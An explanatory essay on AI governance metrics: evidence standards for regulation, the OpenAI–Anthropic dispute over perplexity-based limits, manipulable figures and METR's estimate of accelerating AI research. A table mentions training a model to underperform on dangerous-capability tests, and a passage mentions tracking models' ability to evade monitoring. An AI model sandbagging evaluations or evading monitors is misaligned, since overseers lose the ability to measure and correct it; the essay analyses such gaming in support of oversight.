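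The resemblance among the three shows little about who is right on AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was dismissing evidence that already existed. Casper and colleagues also picked cases in which the danger was real. To learn how often demanding more evidence is a mistake, someone would have to count the false alarms too, just as psychiatrists have to count the harmless patients whom a violence test flags. Ozone depletion, which they mention more briefly, is a better precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look.

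Casper and colleagues distinguish **substantive regulation**, which limits what developers may do with AI, from **process regulation**, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States had met one, by setting up a government AI safety institute.

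Proponents of making developers register large models call the downside practically negligible. That is fair for a form that ten companies fill in, but process rules can be expensive. California's privacy regulations, which consist largely of audits and risk assessments, cost $4.8 billion.

Newsom commissioned the California expert report in the same month as his veto, and Bommasani and colleagues took a middle position in it. They accept a broad range of evidence and recommend "evidence-generating policy", such as published safety information, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harms. Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize, partly because five of its 17 authors had not disclosed industry ties. In that article, however, Bommasani and colleagues demanded a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. The two camps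 therefore largely agree that legislators can require disclosure now and need better evidence before they restrict what companies build, although neither camp quantifies how much better that evidence must be.

An invented example shows what that number depends on. A rule costs $100 million a year and halves the annual risk of a $10 billion disaster. That risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and a year of research would reveal which. After costs, the rule gains $400 million a year if the risk is 10% and loses $95 million a year if it is 0.1%.

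| Policy | Average net gain in year 1 | Average net gain in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $200 million |
| Adopt the rule permanently | $152.5 million | $152.5 million |
| Adopt the rule, then keep or repeal it after a year | $152.5 million | $200 million |

Waiting is better than passing a permanent rule if the rule would last more than about four years, but it is never better than passing a rule that legislators will actually repeal when the evidence goes against it. The argument for waiting therefore depends mainly on how hard laws are to undo. The argument also assumes that the research will happen without a rule, which Casper and colleagues doubt.

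### When a measure becomes a limit

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The usual short version, known as **Goodhart's law**, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Two leading AI companies argued over an example in late 2026.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well successive OpenAI models predict text before any further training. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure is **perplexity**:

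perplexity = exp(average of -log(probability the model gave to each correct token))

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

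Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's proposed speed limit for AI on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code through feedback. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and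 149 on a general index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. According to an account of Kaplan's argument in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a minimum permitted loss that fell over time would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's data support the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two. The same limit would be much more restrictive today, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

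Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's capabilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and would satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a company had changed its training method to evade the limit or to build a better model.

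Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their losses per token, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 130 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.3 and 1.0. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit would bind Anthropic sooner. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would mostly fix this.

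Until now, companies have wanted a low loss and accurate measurements of it, because they use those measurements to plan their training. A limit based on loss would give them a reason to want a high figure instead. This change in incentives is a better reason to distrust the figures than any particular trick for manipulating them, and it would apply to any measure that replaced perplexity.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended AI behavior. This would be displacement within a single company. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

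Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that a flawed standard would give companies something to improve. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had himself called the omission of later training a weakness and proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

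Many governance figures can be manipulated, most easily when the company being judged produces the figure and when changing it takes less effort than reducing the harm.

| Figure | Cheap way to improve it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reported incidents | Monitor less, so fewer incidents come to light | Outside testing and protection for whistleblowers |
| Compliance with a company's own framework | Promise less | Minimum standards set by the state |
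| Harms per model output | Count outputs that nobody reads | A unit fixed in advance |
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | Train the model to do badly on it | Auditors who retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
| Training compute | Use more computing power after training instead | A threshold that counts both |

Incident counts are probably the easiest figures to manipulate, because a company that stops looking for incidents saves money and gets a better figure. Compliance with frameworks that companies write themselves comes next. Deaths and police-recorded crashes are much harder to manipulate, because someone other than the company records them.

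The number needed to regulate is open to manipulation mainly by the people who cite it, because they can choose the unit.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests capping the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. Companies would disclose the shares that go to serving customers, improving capabilities and other research, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosures. Records of computer use are easier to check than a test score, but a company could still label capability research as safety research. The auditor would need to know what the researchers were doing as well as how many chips they used.

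### How long an estimate stays valid

A figure can be out of date even if nobody has manipulated it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

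METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. But progress was already fast before then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024.

Suppose an analyst measured a baseline risk of 1 in 2,000 on models from a year ago, and that each year of progress at the old pace doubles the risk. The doubling is invented. With the 16% effect from the earlier examples, the figures a year later would be:

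| Pace of progress | Baseline risk now | Number needed to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 in 1,000 | 6,250 |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 1 in 760 | 4,700 |
| 1.9 times | 1 in 540 | 3,300 |
| 2.8 times | 1 in 290 | 1,800 |

An official who still used last year's figure of 12,500 would make the rule look much less effective than it was. On these assumptions, the rule that failed in the cost example would reach its break-even risk of 1 in 1,600 after four months at the old pace, or after two months at 1.9 times that pace.

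The risk could also fall. METR measured ability at well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how that translates into harm. At the end of 2025, a legislator still using the early-2025 estimate of how often chatbots responded badly to suicidal users would have greatly overstated the danger of each conversation.

Companies' own risk reports go out of date quickly too. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR published this on November 5, Anthropic had newer internal models from August and September, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

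The same news report casts doubt on the compute thresholds in current laws. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run. That is below the legal threshold in California and New York, and less than a tenth of the figure David Sacks had given for leading models days earlier. The legal definition of a frontier model therefore no longer covers some of the most capable ones, unless other computing the laws count pushes them over the threshold.

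A review date would fix the simplest part of this problem. A legislature could let a baseline risk or threshold expire on a set day unless an agency had recalculated it with current models. The date should be early if a small change in the risk could reverse the decision. It could be later for a rule whose benefits would exceed its costs only if the risk were 100 times higher. Under the assumptions above, the risk would take about three and a half years to rise that far, even at 1.9 times the old pace. An agency should also start its review early if a developer builds a much stronger model.

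Policymakers sometimes have to replace the metric itself. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much higher, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Updating an MMLU threshold every year would therefore achieve nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accordingly advise policymakers to plan for replacing metrics as well as adjusting their values.

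If companies still withhold usage data or redact an evaluator's findings when a figure is due for review, the agency's new figure will have the same gaps as the old one.

### A checklist for reading a figure

Asking eight questions will reveal most of the misuses described here. The last column gives the answers for METR's figure of 1.9, which a campaigner might quote as proof that AI has become twice as dangerous.

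| Item | What to ask | METR's figure of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Per what: developer, product, conversation or mile? | Growth in points on a capability index |
| Period | Over how long? | Since October 2025 |
| Severity | How bad must an outcome be to count? | None: the index measures ability, not harm |
| Baseline | What was the level before the change, in absolute terms? | The pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
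| Comparison | What stands in for the world without the change? | Anthropic's own earlier trend, with no control group |
| Interval | What range fits the data, and does it include no effect? | 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 across methods |
| Date | Which models does it describe, and when will someone update it? | Models up to October 2026, with no update date in the figure itself |
| Producer | Who calculated it, who supplied the data, and who could remove evidence? | METR, unpaid, with data from Anthropic, which could redact the report |
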